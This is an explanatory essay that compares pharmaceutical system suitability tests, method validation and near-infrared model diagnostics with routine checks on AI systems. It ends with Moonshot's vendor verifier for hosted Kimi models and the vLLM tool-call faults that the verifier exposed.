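# Routine suitability checks for AI outputs, modelled on analytical chemistry

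## How a chemistry laboratory checks its own measurements

A system suitability test is a short check that a chemistry laboratory runs each time it uses a measuring system. The analyst measures a material of known composition. If the result is wrong, or varies when the measurement is repeated, the laboratory reports nothing from that instrument until it finds the cause. Drug manufacturers rely on the test because they have to show that their tablets contain what is on the label, and a faulty instrument could lead them to release a bad batch or reject a good one.

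In method validation, a laboratory studies a method thoroughly before relying on it and again after relevant changes. It runs the much smaller suitability test whenever it uses the method. When a result for the product falls outside its limits, the laboratory investigates whether the fault lies in the product or in the measurement.

Anyone who relies on an AI system has a similar problem. An evaluation done in March applies to the model, software and kind of input in use at the time. By June any of these may have changed, perhaps without the user knowing, and the outputs may still look as fluent as before. A chemist in that position would run a small test with a known answer each morning rather than repeat the whole validation. Whether a similar test can work for AI depends a good deal on why it works in chemistry.

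### One tablet assay

The *Quetiapine Fumarate* entry in the Japanese Pharmacopoeia, Japan's official book of drug standards, requires tablets of this antipsychotic drug to contain between 95.0% and 105.0% of the amount on the label. Laboratories check this with an assay, which measures how much active ingredient is present.

In a liquid chromatograph, a pump pushes liquid through a column, which is a steel tube full of fine coated particles. The substances in an injected sample cling to the coating to different degrees, so they leave the column at different times. A detector at the far end registers each substance as a peak, and the area of the peak is proportional to the amount of that substance.

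To run the assay the analyst shakes twenty tablets in water, adds a mixture of water and acetonitrile (a solvent) to make exactly 500 mL, and stirs for four hours to get the drug out. After diluting and filtering the liquid, the analyst injects 50 microlitres of it. Separately the analyst weighs out about 18 mg of a reference standard, which is quetiapine fumarate of established quality, dissolves it to make 100 mL and injects the same volume. In both cases quetiapine leaves the column after about 15 minutes. The amount in one tablet, in milligrams, is then

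M × (A_tablet / A_standard) × (V / 16) × 0.869

where M is the weight of the standard in milligrams, corrected for water, the two A's are the peak areas, and V is the volume in millilitres to which the analyst diluted the tablet solution. The 16 collects the other dilutions and the division by twenty tablets. The factor 0.869 converts the weight of the salt into the weight of quetiapine itself.

Suppose the tablets are labelled 100 mg, V is 100 mL and the standard weighs exactly 18.0 mg. The formula reduces to 97.8 mg times the ratio of the two areas, so a ratio of 1.02 gives 99.7 mg, which passes comfortably. If the detector loses 6% of its sensitivity between measuring the standard and measuring the tablets, the same good tablets measure 93.7 mg and fail. Drift in the other direction is worse for patients, because tablets that hold only 93 mg would measure 95.8 mg after a 3% gain in sensitivity,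 and the batch would pass.

### What validation establishes

Drug regulators and companies agree on common technical guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes them for use in the European Union. The current guideline on validation is EMA's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023). A validation study has to show that a procedure is fit for its intended purpose. Before the study, the laboratory writes down which performance characteristics it will test and what result is acceptable for each.

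A method is specific if nothing else in the sample interferes with the measurement. Tablets contain fillers, and a drug may break down into closely related compounds in storage. If one of these substances leaves the column at the same time as the drug, its peak area adds to the drug's, and the tablet appears to contain more drug than it does. Chemists test for this by adding known impurities to the product, or by deliberately degrading it, and checking that the assay result for the drug is still correct.

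Accuracy is how close a measurement is to the true value. A common way to test it is to mix the tablet's other ingredients without the drug, add a known weight of drug, run the full procedure and see how much of the drug it measures. The EMA gives three replicates at each of three concentrations as an example of enough data.

Precision is the scatter among repeated measurements. Repeatability is the scatter under the same conditions over a short time, and measuring it takes at least nine determinations across the method's range, or six at the full test concentration. Intermediate precision is the scatter across different days, analysts and instruments within one laboratory, and reproducibility is the scatter between laboratories. Laboratories check more than repeatability because a method can give consistent results on one instrument in one afternoon and a different answer the following week.

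Range is the interval over which the method has acceptable accuracy, precision and response. For the assay of a product, it typically runs from 80% to 120% of the declared content, and the laboratory tests at least five concentrations to check that the response follows a straight line. A reading of 60% might well be correct, but the laboratory has not shown that the method is accurate that far below its range.

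During development, the chemists also deliberately vary the conditions (temperature, flow rate, the acidity of the liquid) to find out which changes the method tolerates and which conditions need control.

This evidence applies only to the procedure as the laboratory ran it. If the laboratory changes the procedure, it has to revalidate fully or in part, depending on which characteristics the change could affect. Switching to a different physical principle requires full validation of the new procedure. Even if an unchanged procedure moves to another site, the new site must repeat some of the validation, compare results on the same samples, or justify in writing why it did neither.

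Chromatography has unusually explicit rules about which changes to a method are harmless and which are serious. The European, Japanese and US pharmacopoeias signed off a shared chapter in September 2021, according to *G-20 Chromatography* from Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA). The Japanese version, the Japanese Pharmacopoeia's *2.00 Chromatography*, allows a laboratory using a constant liquid mixture to change the column length and particle size, provided the ratio of length to particle size stays between 25% below and 50% above the original. The laboratory may not replace one type of coating with another. Any change not on the list of permitted adjustments requires revalidation, and even after a permitted adjustment the method has to pass the suitability test.

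### The system suitability test

Validation cannot show that the instrument is working on the day of a measurement. The column may have worn, or someone may have mixed the liquid slightly wrong. The companion guideline, EMA's *ICH Q14 Guideline on analytical procedure development* (2023), covers this with the system suitability test, which typically uses one or more predefined materials to verify that the measuring system and the operations around it are "fit for the intended purpose during the time period of analysis". The test is part of the analytical procedure, and the results are valid only if it passes. The laboratory also needs acceptance limits, set in advance, to decide whether the test passes. Q14 ties these limits to the performance that the procedure has to deliver.

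For the quetiapine tablets, the analyst injects the standard solution six times. The six peak areas should be nearly identical. Their relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the mean, as a percentage) may not exceed 1.0%. This limit is typical, and the model texts for assays in PMDA's *Guideline for Drafting Monographs for the Japanese Pharmacopoeia, Nineteenth Edition* (2025) also use six injections and a 1.0% limit.

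A good instrument varies far less than the limit allows. In *Analysis of Gefitinib listed in the Japanese Pharmacopoeia 18th Edition*, a demonstration by the instrument maker JASCO using a cancer drug, the six areas ranged from 4,922,389 to 4,937,250 in the detector's units. Their mean was 4,930,397 and their standard deviation was 5,153, which gives a relative standard deviation of about 0.1%, a tenth of the limit.

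Steady areas are no use if two substances overlap, so many procedures also set a minimum for resolution, the distance between two neighbouring peaks relative to their widths:

resolution = 1.18 × (t₂ − t₁) / (w₁ + w₂)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the times at which the peaks appear, and w₁ and w₂ are their widths at half height. A resolution of 1.5 counts as complete separation. Two peaks at 13 and 15 minutes, each 0.4 minutes wide, have a resolution of 2.95. If the column ages and the peaks become twice as wide, the resolution drops to just under 1.5, even though the peaks have not moved. JASCO measured a resolution of 9.0 between gefitinib and a second compound, against a required minimum of 5.

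The quetiapine tablet assay has a minimum plate number of 7,000 instead of a resolution limit. The plate number measures how sharp a single peak is, and PMDA accepts it as a substitute where no suitable second substance is available. With this minimum, a peak at 15 minutes can be no more than about 25 seconds wide at half height.

The remaining check is for tailing. An ideal peak is symmetrical. If a peak has a long trailing edge, it is hard to decide where the peak ends and how large its area is. The symmetry factor is the width of the peak at one twentieth of its height, divided by twice the distance from its leading edge to its centre line. A symmetrical peak has a factor of 1.0. A peak that starts 0.40 minutes before its centre line and ends 0.72 minutes after it has a factor of 1.4, which is within the limit of 1.5 for quetiapine tablets. If an entry has no limit of its own, the shared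 chapter's general limit of 0.8 to 1.8 applies.

For assays of pure substances, the shared chapter uses a formula to derive the permitted scatter from the product's own limits, so a tighter product limit requires a steadier instrument. If the substance may contain at most 102% of the nominal amount, six injections may have a relative standard deviation of up to 0.85%. With only three injections the maximum is 0.41%, because three readings can agree by chance. PMDA allows fewer than six injections when each takes a long time, provided the laboratory tightens the limit on scatter to compensate. Six injections of quetiapine, for example, occupy the instrument for at least an hour and a half before it measures any tablets.

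This test misses some faults because it uses only injections of the standard. Suppose the analyst misweighs the standard by 3%. All six injections still agree and the peaks are still sharp, yet every tablet result will be off by 3%. Relative standard deviation measures only scatter, so it doesn't reveal the error. The standard also never goes through the four hours of stirring that get the drug out of the tablets. If the stirring is inadequate, some of the drug stays in the solids and the result comes out low, but the suitability test still passes. To catch extraction faults like this, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own laboratories use an additional control, a sample that resembles the real ones and goes through the entire preparation with them, as described in *Ensuring the Quality of Test Results* (2019).

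### Standards in the middle of a run

Passing a suitability check shows only that the system was working at the time of the check. The shared chapter therefore requires the system to meet its suitability limits throughout the procedure, and analysts inject standards before the samples and again between or after them. FDA has its laboratories begin and end each batch with control material, generally with one control for every twenty samples. The standards that check calibration during a run should read between 90% and 110% of their known value unless the laboratory has set its own limits.

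If one of these later standards fails, FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) recommends that the laboratory mark all the data from the suspect period and not use them. The laboratory should then identify the cause of the malfunction and, if possible, correct it, before deciding whether to use any data from before that period. The document is guidance, so manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

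Suppose a laboratory injects a standard after every twenty samples, which take five hours at 15 minutes an injection. The standards pass at 9:00 and 14:00 but fail at 19:00. The results from after 14:00 are suspect, but the laboratory can probably keep the earlier ones, because the standards on either side of them passed. Without the 14:00 standard, the whole day's results would be in doubt. A passed check therefore limits how far back the laboratory must trace a fault found later. How often to inject a standard depends partly on how much work the laboratory is willing to discard.

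The limit only holds for faults that the standard would have revealed, which is presumably why FDA wants the cause found before any decision about the earlier data. If a lamp in the detector began to fail at 16:00, the morning's results are safe. If the cause was a standard solution made up wrongly the day before, the passes at 9:00 and 14:00 are little evidence that the results are sound, and the laboratory has to review its data back to when the solution was made. A brief fault between two good standards could also go undetected. FDA suggests injecting the same solution again when an analyst suspects such a fault, but concedes that these suspicions are hard to prove.

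### Unsuitable samples and out-of-specification results

Some procedures need a check on the particular sample as well as on the system. In Q14 EMA calls this a sample suitability assessment. The response of the sample has to meet criteria fixed beforehand, generally by resembling the response of a reference material, and there may also be a cap on interfering signals from whatever else the sample contains. Laboratories often use it for biological drugs. In a potency test on living cells, for instance, the cells react more strongly as the dose rises, and the laboratory compares the curve for the sample with the curve for the reference. If the two curves have different shapes, no single number can express how potent the sample is relative to the reference, even with the cells and the equipment in perfect order. (Where the method is a statistical model, software can check whether a sample lies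 within the range of data behind the model.)

When a sample fails this assessment, the laboratory has no valid result for it, so the failure does not show that the product is bad. A failed system suitability test also leaves the laboratory without a valid result, and it provides no information about the tablets.

FDA defines an out-of-specification result as any test result outside the specifications or acceptance criteria set in a drug application, in an official compendium or by the manufacturer. The 93.7 mg reading for a 100 mg quetiapine tablet would be one. The cause lies in either the measurement or the manufacturing, and US regulations require the company to investigate even if it has already rejected the batch, because other batches may share the fault. FDA advises companies not to attribute such a result to analytical error until an investigation has clearly established a cause in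 the laboratory. A passed suitability test makes some measurement faults unlikely, but a weighing error or a poor extraction remains possible.

### The same scheme for an AI system

The chemistry guidelines barely mention AI. In its discussion of statistical calibration models in Q14, EMA says that machine learning "could use similar principles" but gives no details. The application to AI below is therefore an analogy that needs to be tested.

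Validation carries over most easily. An organisation evaluates an AI system for a stated purpose, and the evidence holds for the conditions of the evaluation. These validated conditions include at least the following:

- the model version, down to the exact set of numerical parameters;
- the serving software, meaning the programs and hardware that run the model, with settings such as numerical precision and how much randomness goes into each answer;
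- the prompt and the surrounding software, for example standing instructions, a document search that feeds the model, or a filter on its output;
- the input population: whose questions, which scanners, what languages;
- the intended use, since a draft that a lawyer will read needs less accuracy than a letter that goes straight to a client.

The counterpart of the standard solution is a control prompt, an input with a known or reference answer. The operator sends it to the system, compares the response with the reference and applies an acceptance limit. Since a language model may answer the same question differently each time, the operator would usually need replicates, as the chemist does. The counterpart of the sample suitability assessment is a check on each real input. If an input fails, the system should abstain, which means giving no result. The out-of-specification result also has a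 counterpart. If a fraud detector that normally flags 2% of insurance claims flags 9% one week, the cause may be a wave of fraud or a fault in the detector.

A system can leave its validated conditions in three ways, and the checks detect some of these better than others. One is a change to the system itself, as when a company that hosts a model switches to lower-precision arithmetic to save memory and some answers get worse. Control prompts suit this case best, because the inputs and the right answers have stayed the same and only the system has changed. They detect the change only if it affects the system's answers to them.

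An input shift occurs when the inputs differ from those used in validation. For example, a tool validated on X-rays of adults starts to receive X-rays of children. The system still handles the operator's unchanged control images as well as before, so the check passes every day even though the results for the children may be wrong. Only a check on the incoming images could catch this before someone uses the result.

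In a concept shift, the correct answer to the same input changes. For example, a tax assistant gives the right rate until the end of December, but a new rate comes into force on 1 January. Checking whether the input is familiar doesn't help much, because the question is an ordinary one. The control prompt may also pass if its reference answer is as out of date as the model. Somebody has to notice that the law has changed and update the reference. Chemists have less trouble of this kind because a milligram of quetiapine stays the same from year to year.

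The quetiapine in the standard solution and the quetiapine from the tablets are the same molecule, so they behave the same way in the column. The assay also produces a single number within a narrow range. A control prompt, however, is one of an enormous number of questions that users might ask an AI system, and a system that answers it well may do badly on the next one. We therefore can't infer from the chemistry how much a passed check is worth for AI.

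This division of labour needs testing to establish whether it can detect, before anyone uses an AI system's outputs, that the system has left its validated conditions. For each check, the answer depends on what the operator checked, what reference they used, how soon they got the result, and which faults the check could not have revealed.

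## Near-infrared drug testing, where the method is a statistical model

The arithmetic of the quetiapine assay is simple because the column has already separated the drug from everything else in the tablet. Many manufacturers also use a method with no separation, in which a spectrometer shines near-infrared (NIR) light on a whole tablet and records how much the tablet absorbs at several hundred wavelengths. This takes seconds and leaves the tablet intact. But the drug, the fillers and any moisture absorb at overlapping wavelengths, and even the tablet's hardness alters the spectrum, so no single wavelength gives the amount of drug. The manufacturer has to fit a statistical model to example tablets and use it to convert each new spectrum into a drug content.

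Near-infrared testing is probably the routine drug laboratory procedure most like an AI system. Its statistical model is built from examples, and it can return a plausible number for a tablet quite unlike any of them. Regulators therefore expect a check on every measurement before anyone relies on the number.

### From a spectrum to a drug content

The example tablets form the calibration set. For each one, the laboratory records the spectrum and measures the drug content with a trusted reference method, such as liquid chromatography. FDA's *Development and Submission of Near Infrared Analytical Procedures* (2021) recommends a wider range of drug contents than the product limits allow, so that the model can also measure tablets outside those limits. The set should include material from several suppliers or manufacturing lots, because a model can only account for the kinds of variation in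 its calibration set.

Absorbances at neighbouring wavelengths tend to rise and fall together, so the hundreds of absorbances vary in only a few independent ways. A latent variable is a weighted sum of the absorbances that captures one of these patterns. A tablet's value on a latent variable is its score. Software chooses the weights, then fits a formula that calculates drug content from the scores.

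Suppose a spectrometer measured only four wavelengths. The laboratory subtracts the average calibration spectrum from each new one and uses two latent variables:

- the first has weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and follows the amount of drug;
- the second has weights of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and follows moisture.

A tablet whose absorbances exceed the average by 0.75, 0.75, 1.75 and 1.75 has scores of 2.5 and −1.0. If the fitted formula is 100% plus 4% times the first score, the tablet contains 110% of the labelled amount.

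A model can fit the calibration set well and still be unreliable. If the strong tablets in the set all happened to be dry, the model might be measuring water instead of the drug. EMA's *Guideline on the use of Near Infrared Spectroscopy by the pharmaceutical industry* warns of such chance correlations and calls for validation on an independent set of samples. Using too many latent variables also makes the model fit noise in the calibration set and predict new tablets badly.

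### Distance within the model, and what the model cannot reconstruct

In Q14, EMA describes two kinds of diagnostic for these models. One measures how far a sample lies from the calibration samples within the model, and a common choice is Hotelling's T-squared. It is the sum of the squared scores, each divided by the variance of that score in the calibration set:

T² = t₁²/s₁² + t₂²/s₂² + …

Say the calibration set has 60 tablets, and the two scores have standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5. The tablet above has a T-squared of (2.5/1.0)² + (−1.0/0.5)² = 6.25 + 4 = 10.25. For normally distributed scores, *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) gives a relation from which the limit follows:

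limit = F × r(n² − 1) / (n(n − r))

Here n is the number of calibration samples, r is the number of latent variables, and F is a value from a standard statistical table. With 60 samples and two latent variables, F is 3.16 at the 95% level and the limit is about 6.5, so the tablet fails, even though each score would have passed if checked alone.

At the 99% level the limit is 10.3, and the same tablet just passes. The 95% limit is stricter but rejects about one ordinary tablet in twenty. At that rate, a laboratory that measures ten tablets per batch would get at least one false alarm in roughly 40% of good batches.

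The other diagnostic is the spectral residual, which chemists often call Q. The software rebuilds the spectrum by multiplying each latent variable's weights by its score and adding the results. Q is the sum of the squared differences between the real spectrum and the rebuilt one. For the strong tablet, the rebuilt spectrum is 0.75, 0.75, 1.75 and 1.75, the same as the real one, so Q is zero. The tablet has more drug than usual, but the model's latent variables fully account for its spectrum.

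If an otherwise average tablet has a contaminant that absorbs only at the first wavelength and adds 0.6 there, both scores are 0.3 and T-squared is 0.45, far below its limit. The model's estimate is an unremarkable 101.2% of the labelled drug. But the rebuilt spectrum is 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0, which doesn't match the measured one, so Q is 0.18. If the limit for Q is 0.02, the value that 95% of the calibration tablets fall below, this tablet's Q is nine times the limit.

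A laboratory needs both diagnostics, T-squared and the residual. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) uses the same rule for industrial plants, where a measurement counts as fault-free only if both are within their limits.

### How much a failed diagnostic matters

In *A Calibration Model Maintenance Roadmap*, Barry Wise and Robert Roginski of Eigenvector Research, a company that makes software for such models, compared the two kinds of failure on synthetic data. They built a model with five latent variables to measure iso-octane in a mixture with three other chemicals. The typical prediction error was 0.22 units on 30 ordinary test samples. It rose only to 0.33 on 30 samples with unusual combinations of the same chemicals, although some of these had a T-squared more than four times the 95% limit.

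They then added xylene, which the calibration samples did not contain. Its concentration never exceeded 6 units, while the other chemicals averaged between 14 and 38. Many samples had a Q of 10 to 20 times the limit, and the error rose to 2.66, about twelve times its ordinary value. In a linear system like this one, the model can extrapolate to higher concentrations of the chemicals in its calibration samples, but even a small amount of a new chemical biases the result.

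Neither diagnostic measures the error itself, though. A high value means that the prediction is untrustworthy, and it may still be correct. The cause can also be hard to identify, because a new ingredient and a shifted wavelength scale in the spectrometer both raise Q. In Wise and Roginski's slides, *Model Maintenance* (2014), the recommended way to tell them apart is to measure standard samples as well:

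| Problem | T-squared | Residual Q | Agreement with reference method | Standard samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample outside calibration range | High | Low to moderate | Good to fair | Good |
| New variation in the samples | Fair to high | High | Fair to poor | Good |
| Changed relation between substance and spectrum | Fair to moderate | High | Fair to poor | Good |
| Changed instrument | Moderate to high | High | Fair to poor | Poor |

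An AI operator would face the same ambiguity. If the diagnostics fail on real inputs but the control prompts pass, the inputs are more likely to have changed than the system.

Wise and Roginski also prefer to derive limits from known faults, because a 95% limit only describes how the calibration samples vary. For a laboratory instrument whose wavelength scale tended to slip, they shifted the spectra in an existing validation set by up to one detector pixel in each direction, in steps of a tenth of a pixel, and recorded the prediction error, T-squared and Q at each step. They could then set the limits at the T-squared and Q values that corresponded to the largest error they would accept. This bases the limits on how much error a fault causes, but only for faults that somebody has thought to simulate.

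The checks also need validation. EMA's Q2 example of an NIR tablet assay includes a test of whether the procedure rejects materials it does not cover, such as a filler or a close chemical relative of the drug.

### Errors that pass both diagnostics

NIR measures the concentration of drug in a tablet, but the patient's dose also depends on the tablet's weight. Suppose a tablet should weigh 400 mg and contain 100 mg of drug, which is 25%. If the press underfills the mould and produces a 368 mg tablet from the same powder, the concentration is still 25%. The spectrum can look normal and pass the T-squared and Q checks, and the model reports 100% of the label amount even though the tablet contains only 92 mg. The remedy is to weigh each tablet and correct the result, as FDA recommends, rather than to improve the diagnostics.

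An error in the reference values also goes undetected, much as a misweighed standard does in the suitability test. If the chromatography results used to calibrate the model were all 3% too high, every prediction would also be 3% too high.

A contaminant can also escape detection if its spectrum resembles a pattern already in the model. In the four-wavelength example, a contaminant that adds 0.2 at every wavelength raises the first score by 0.4 and the reported content by 1.6 percentage points, yet T-squared is only 0.16 and Q is zero. Wise and Roginski think the diagnostics are unlikely to miss a change that harms the predictions, but accept that it can happen and urge users to compare the model with a reference method as well.

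### Diagnostics, confirmatory testing and reassessment

Q14 combines the diagnostics with this slower comparison. Before routine use, the company writes a maintenance plan that sets the limits for the diagnostics and the frequency of confirmatory testing. In a confirmatory test, the laboratory compares the model's predictions with results from the reference method or with the known values of reference samples. EMA expects extra tests after events such as instrument maintenance or an unexpected change in manufacturing.

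Annex B of Q14 includes an example of an NIR model that measures the drug content of uncoated tablets before their release. The model is considered high-impact because a wrong prediction could send bad tablets to patients. The company runs diagnostics in real time and compares the model with the reference method, either at intervals it must justify scientifically or after particular events. For a low-impact model that monitors powder blending during development, this comparison is necessary only where applicable.

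A failed diagnostic or confirmatory test, or a worrying trend, can trigger a reassessment. The company may have to add samples to the calibration set, rebuild the model and validate it again. If the cause is something like a misaligned sample holder, the company repairs the equipment and leaves the model unchanged. Sometimes only the maintenance plan needs to change.

Vertex Pharmaceuticals uses this kind of scheme for Trikafta, a tablet with three active ingredients. Larry McDermott, a scientist at the company, describes it in Spectroscopy's *Process Analytical Technology (PAT) Model Lifecycle Management* (2023). Nine models check the content of the blended powder. If the spectrum fits a model badly or lies too far from the centre of its calibration data, the software suppresses the result and alerts the operator. Vertex also runs a parallel testing challenge once a year. An error that passes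 both diagnostics could therefore persist for months, although the feeders that weigh the ingredients provide a second, independent estimate of the powder's composition.

EMA calls it "poor scientific practice" to apply the model to a spectrum that has failed. The laboratory should test the sample with the reference method instead. If the sample proves authentic, the laboratory may add it to the calibration data and revalidate the model. An out-of-specification result is a different problem, because a bad tablet may still produce a spectrum that resembles the calibration data. The company must investigate this too, and may not simply switch to the reference method. It can release the batch if the investigation traces the result to the measurement and the reference method shows the batch meets its specification. The company should suspend the NIR procedure while it updates the model, but it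 can keep manufacturing with the reference method.

### The cost of maintenance

Wise and Roginski write that many applications of process chemistry fail because people assumed that the model and instrument would keep working as they did on the first day. They advise planning and budgeting for recalibration before the model goes into use. They give no figure for the cost, and their company sells software for the job, but Vertex's experience supports their advice. McDermott estimates that a typical update can take up to two months. One model wrongly flagged powder that chromatography showed to be within its limits, because the model's calibration set contained too little variation. Vertex needed five weeks to add samples, adjust the wavelength range, validate the new model and put it into use. Production began in mid-2019 with three sets of models, and by early 2023 the company had updated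 two of them.

One cheaper option is to correct a constant error by adding a fixed amount to each result, but if a laboratory has to do this repeatedly, the cause is probably something variable that the correction cannot remove. Another is to choose a model with fewer latent variables, which tends to be less accurate at first but degrades less when the samples change. Wise and Roginski have seen modellers do the opposite, fitting the calibration data too closely and updating often, which they consider riskier and more work.

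### Why neural networks are harder to check this way

Q14 gives no details on neural networks, but the standards body ASTM included them alongside older statistical models in a 2010 edition, since superseded, of its *Standard Practice for Validation of Empirically Derived Multivariate Calibrations*. That edition requires the user to validate the models against an accepted reference method, and the results apply only to the type of material and the individual measurement system used in the validation.

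T-squared is harder to use on a network for images or text than on a small chemical calibration. The network represents each input by a long list of learned numbers, called features. Suppose there are 4,096 of them, all independent and normally distributed with known variances. An ordinary input then has a T-squared of about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90, and the 95% limit is near 4,246. An input that lies ten standard deviations from the mean on one feature adds only about 100, so it usually passes. In the two-variable tablet model, three standard deviations on one score are enough to fail. Real features are also correlated, and to allow for that the operator would have to estimate more than eight million variances and covariances. Compressing the features into a few latent variables makes the statistics manageable, but the operator has little basis for deciding which features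 are safe to discard.

The experiments in *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (2022) show that the approach can work, though unevenly. They compare a network's internal features for new data with those for a reference set. In one set of results, all six methods flagged all of the changed data when the reference set had 100 samples. Five of them flagged 91% to 93% with 2,000 samples and 77% to 83% with 4,000, while the sixth flagged 5% and 10%. A laboratory would need to test such a method on its own data before relying on it.

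The residual is even harder to transfer. In NIR, the software compares the rebuilt spectrum with everything the spectrometer recorded. A check on a network's features starts after the network has processed the input, and by then the relevant difference may be gone. If a network trained on adult X-rays discards the signs that a patient is a child, the features it computes from a child's X-ray may look like those from an adult's.

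Chemists also have a physical theory of the signal. Each substance adds to the absorbance roughly in proportion to its amount, so the model still fits the spectrum of an unusually strong tablet, while most contaminants leave a residual. Chemists can also compare the model's weights with the spectrum of the pure drug to check whether the model is measuring the drug. No comparable law relates a network's features to the correct answer. Adding the word "not" to a legal question may reverse the answer while barely changing the features. Translating the question into Finnish may change the features a great deal, even though the answer stays the same.

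Finally, the laboratory can send any doubtful tablet for chromatography and learn its true content, usually within a day. Some AI outputs can be checked in a similar way. If a system reads totals from invoices, a clerk can check fifty of them each week. But competent experts may disagree about the right answer for a legal memo or a summary of a patient's history, and the outcome of a disease prediction may take years to appear. In these cases the operator can still measure how unusual an input is, but can't reliably find out how much error to expect at a given level of unusualness, and so can't tell where to set the limit.

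## Moonshot's test of companies that host its Kimi models

A drug company that doubts a near-infrared reading can test the tablet again by chromatography. Users of a language model rarely have a second method like that, but they may have access to another copy of the same model for comparison. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used this idea to build a check for its Kimi models, and the check comes close to a system suitability test.

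Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, the numerical parameters learned in training, so other companies can host the models on their own hardware and sell access to them. Moonshot reported in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that performance varied between hosts and that customers had no easy way to check it. Its K2 Vendor Verifier sends a fixed set of control prompts to a host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service, the reference deployment.

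### Why the same weights behave differently

A host needs a lot of software besides the weights. The software first turns the conversation into one text, marking where each speaker's turn begins. It runs the model on this text to get a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks a token, and repeats until the answer is complete. A program called a parser then separates the answer from any commands meant for other software.

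Hosts make their own choices at each of these stages. Some store the weights at lower precision to save memory, which is called quantisation. Others cut off long answers or use a different temperature, the setting that controls how randomly each token is picked. When users complained of odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, a Kimi model that reasons at length before it answers, Moonshot traced many of the cases to wrong values for settings such as temperature. It describes the investigation in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, and says it later found subtler differences between hosts that were just as widespread.

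Other models also perform differently depending on the host. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a comparison in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the same mathematics competition at several hosts and got surprisingly different scores.

### Does the host call a tool when the reference does?

The original verifier tests tool calls, which are structured requests that the model writes to other software, for example to search the web. The software carries out each request and returns the result to the model. An agent may make dozens of these calls in a row, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

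Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* consists of 4,000 requests. For each one, the verifier records whether the host's copy called a tool and whether the reference did. Precision is the share of the host's calls that the reference also made. Recall is the share of the reference's calls that the host also made. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one test, the host called a tool on 1,325 requests, the reference did on 1,274, and both did on 1,086. Precision is 1,086/1,325, or 82.0%, and recall is 1,086/1,274, or 85.2%. That gives an F1 of 83.6%.

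This looks less mediocre when compared with how closely repeated runs of Moonshot's own service match. The model picks tokens partly at random, so the company ran the service several times and compared the runs. The average F1 was 84% for K2-0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking. If each K2 Thinking run makes about 1,960 calls, an F1 of 76% means that two runs make opposite decisions on nearly a quarter of the prompts. By comparison, JASCO's chromatograph repeated its peak areas to within about 0.1%.

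Moonshot set its acceptance limits at 80% for K2-0905 and 73% for K2 Thinking, a little below the lowest agreement it had seen between its own runs. The reference calls a tool on about half of the K2 Thinking prompts, so a host that called one every time would still score about 66%. One host, Chutes, called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests and scored 68.1%.

The verifier also counts malformed calls. Every tool comes with a schema, a description of the form its inputs must take, and schema accuracy is the share of calls that conform to it. A few of Moonshot's results for K2-0905, from 15 November 2025, show why F1 isn't enough:

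| Host | Tool calls | F1 | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (reference) | 1,274 | – | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 80% or more | 100% |
| Together | 1,266 | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Groq's copy never produced a malformed call, but its decisions differed from the reference too often. Together's copy met the F1 limit, although more than a quarter of its calls broke the schema. Moonshot set a limit only for F1, so customers have to decide how many malformed calls to accept.

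### Three faults in vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives the most detailed account of a failed check. An engineer ran K2-0905 on vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, and got 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The vLLM copy attempted only 248 calls, so F1 could not have exceeded 32% even if Moonshot's service had made all of those calls too.

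Most requests that should have led to a tool call had ended in plain text. The engineer built the full prompt separately and sent it directly to the model, bypassing the part of vLLM that normally builds it. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault was in how vLLM prepared the prompt. The prompt has to end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Kimi's software adds this marker when a certain option is on, but it accepted the option through a catch-all parameter instead of declaring it by name. As a security precaution, vLLM passes on only declared options, so it silently dropped this one. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as unstructured text instead of replying to the user. Moonshot fixed this by declaring the option.

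The second fault affected conversations in which an earlier message had an empty text field. vLLM converted the empty field into a list containing one empty item. Kimi's template, the code that lays out the prompt, could handle only plain text, so it inserted the list's programming notation into the conversation. Moonshot changed the template to handle both plain text and lists.

The third problem was in vLLM's parser, which found the tool's name by splitting each call's identifier at the dot. Kimi's documentation requires identifiers such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote just "search:2", often after older messages in the conversation had used that style. The parser then failed and vLLM discarded an otherwise valid call. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming old identifiers before the model receives them, and the company advised other hosts to do the same.

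The results table in vLLM's account shows 1,325 attempted calls after the repairs, of which 1,007 were valid. F1 was 83.57%, about the same as Moonshot's average agreement with itself, which is the test in the worked example. Schema accuracy fell from 88% to 76%, so anyone who tracked only that percentage would have concluded that the repairs made things worse.

The engineer found that some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to an unavailable tool. vLLM had no equivalent. Four commercial hosts had schema accuracies between 71% and 73% in November, possibly for the same reason.

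### The six tests of 2026

Moonshot released a broader successor, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, together with its K2.6 model. It has six parts, chosen to expose different faults:

| Test | Task | Fault it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter check | Short requests with permitted and forbidden settings | The host accepts wrong settings |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | Broken image handling |
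| MMMU Pro | Questions about varied images | Faulty preparation of images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics with very long answers | Cache errors and damage from quantisation |
| Tool calls | The original verifier's test | Mistimed or malformed calls |
| SWE-Bench | Programming as an agent | Failures over a whole multi-step task |

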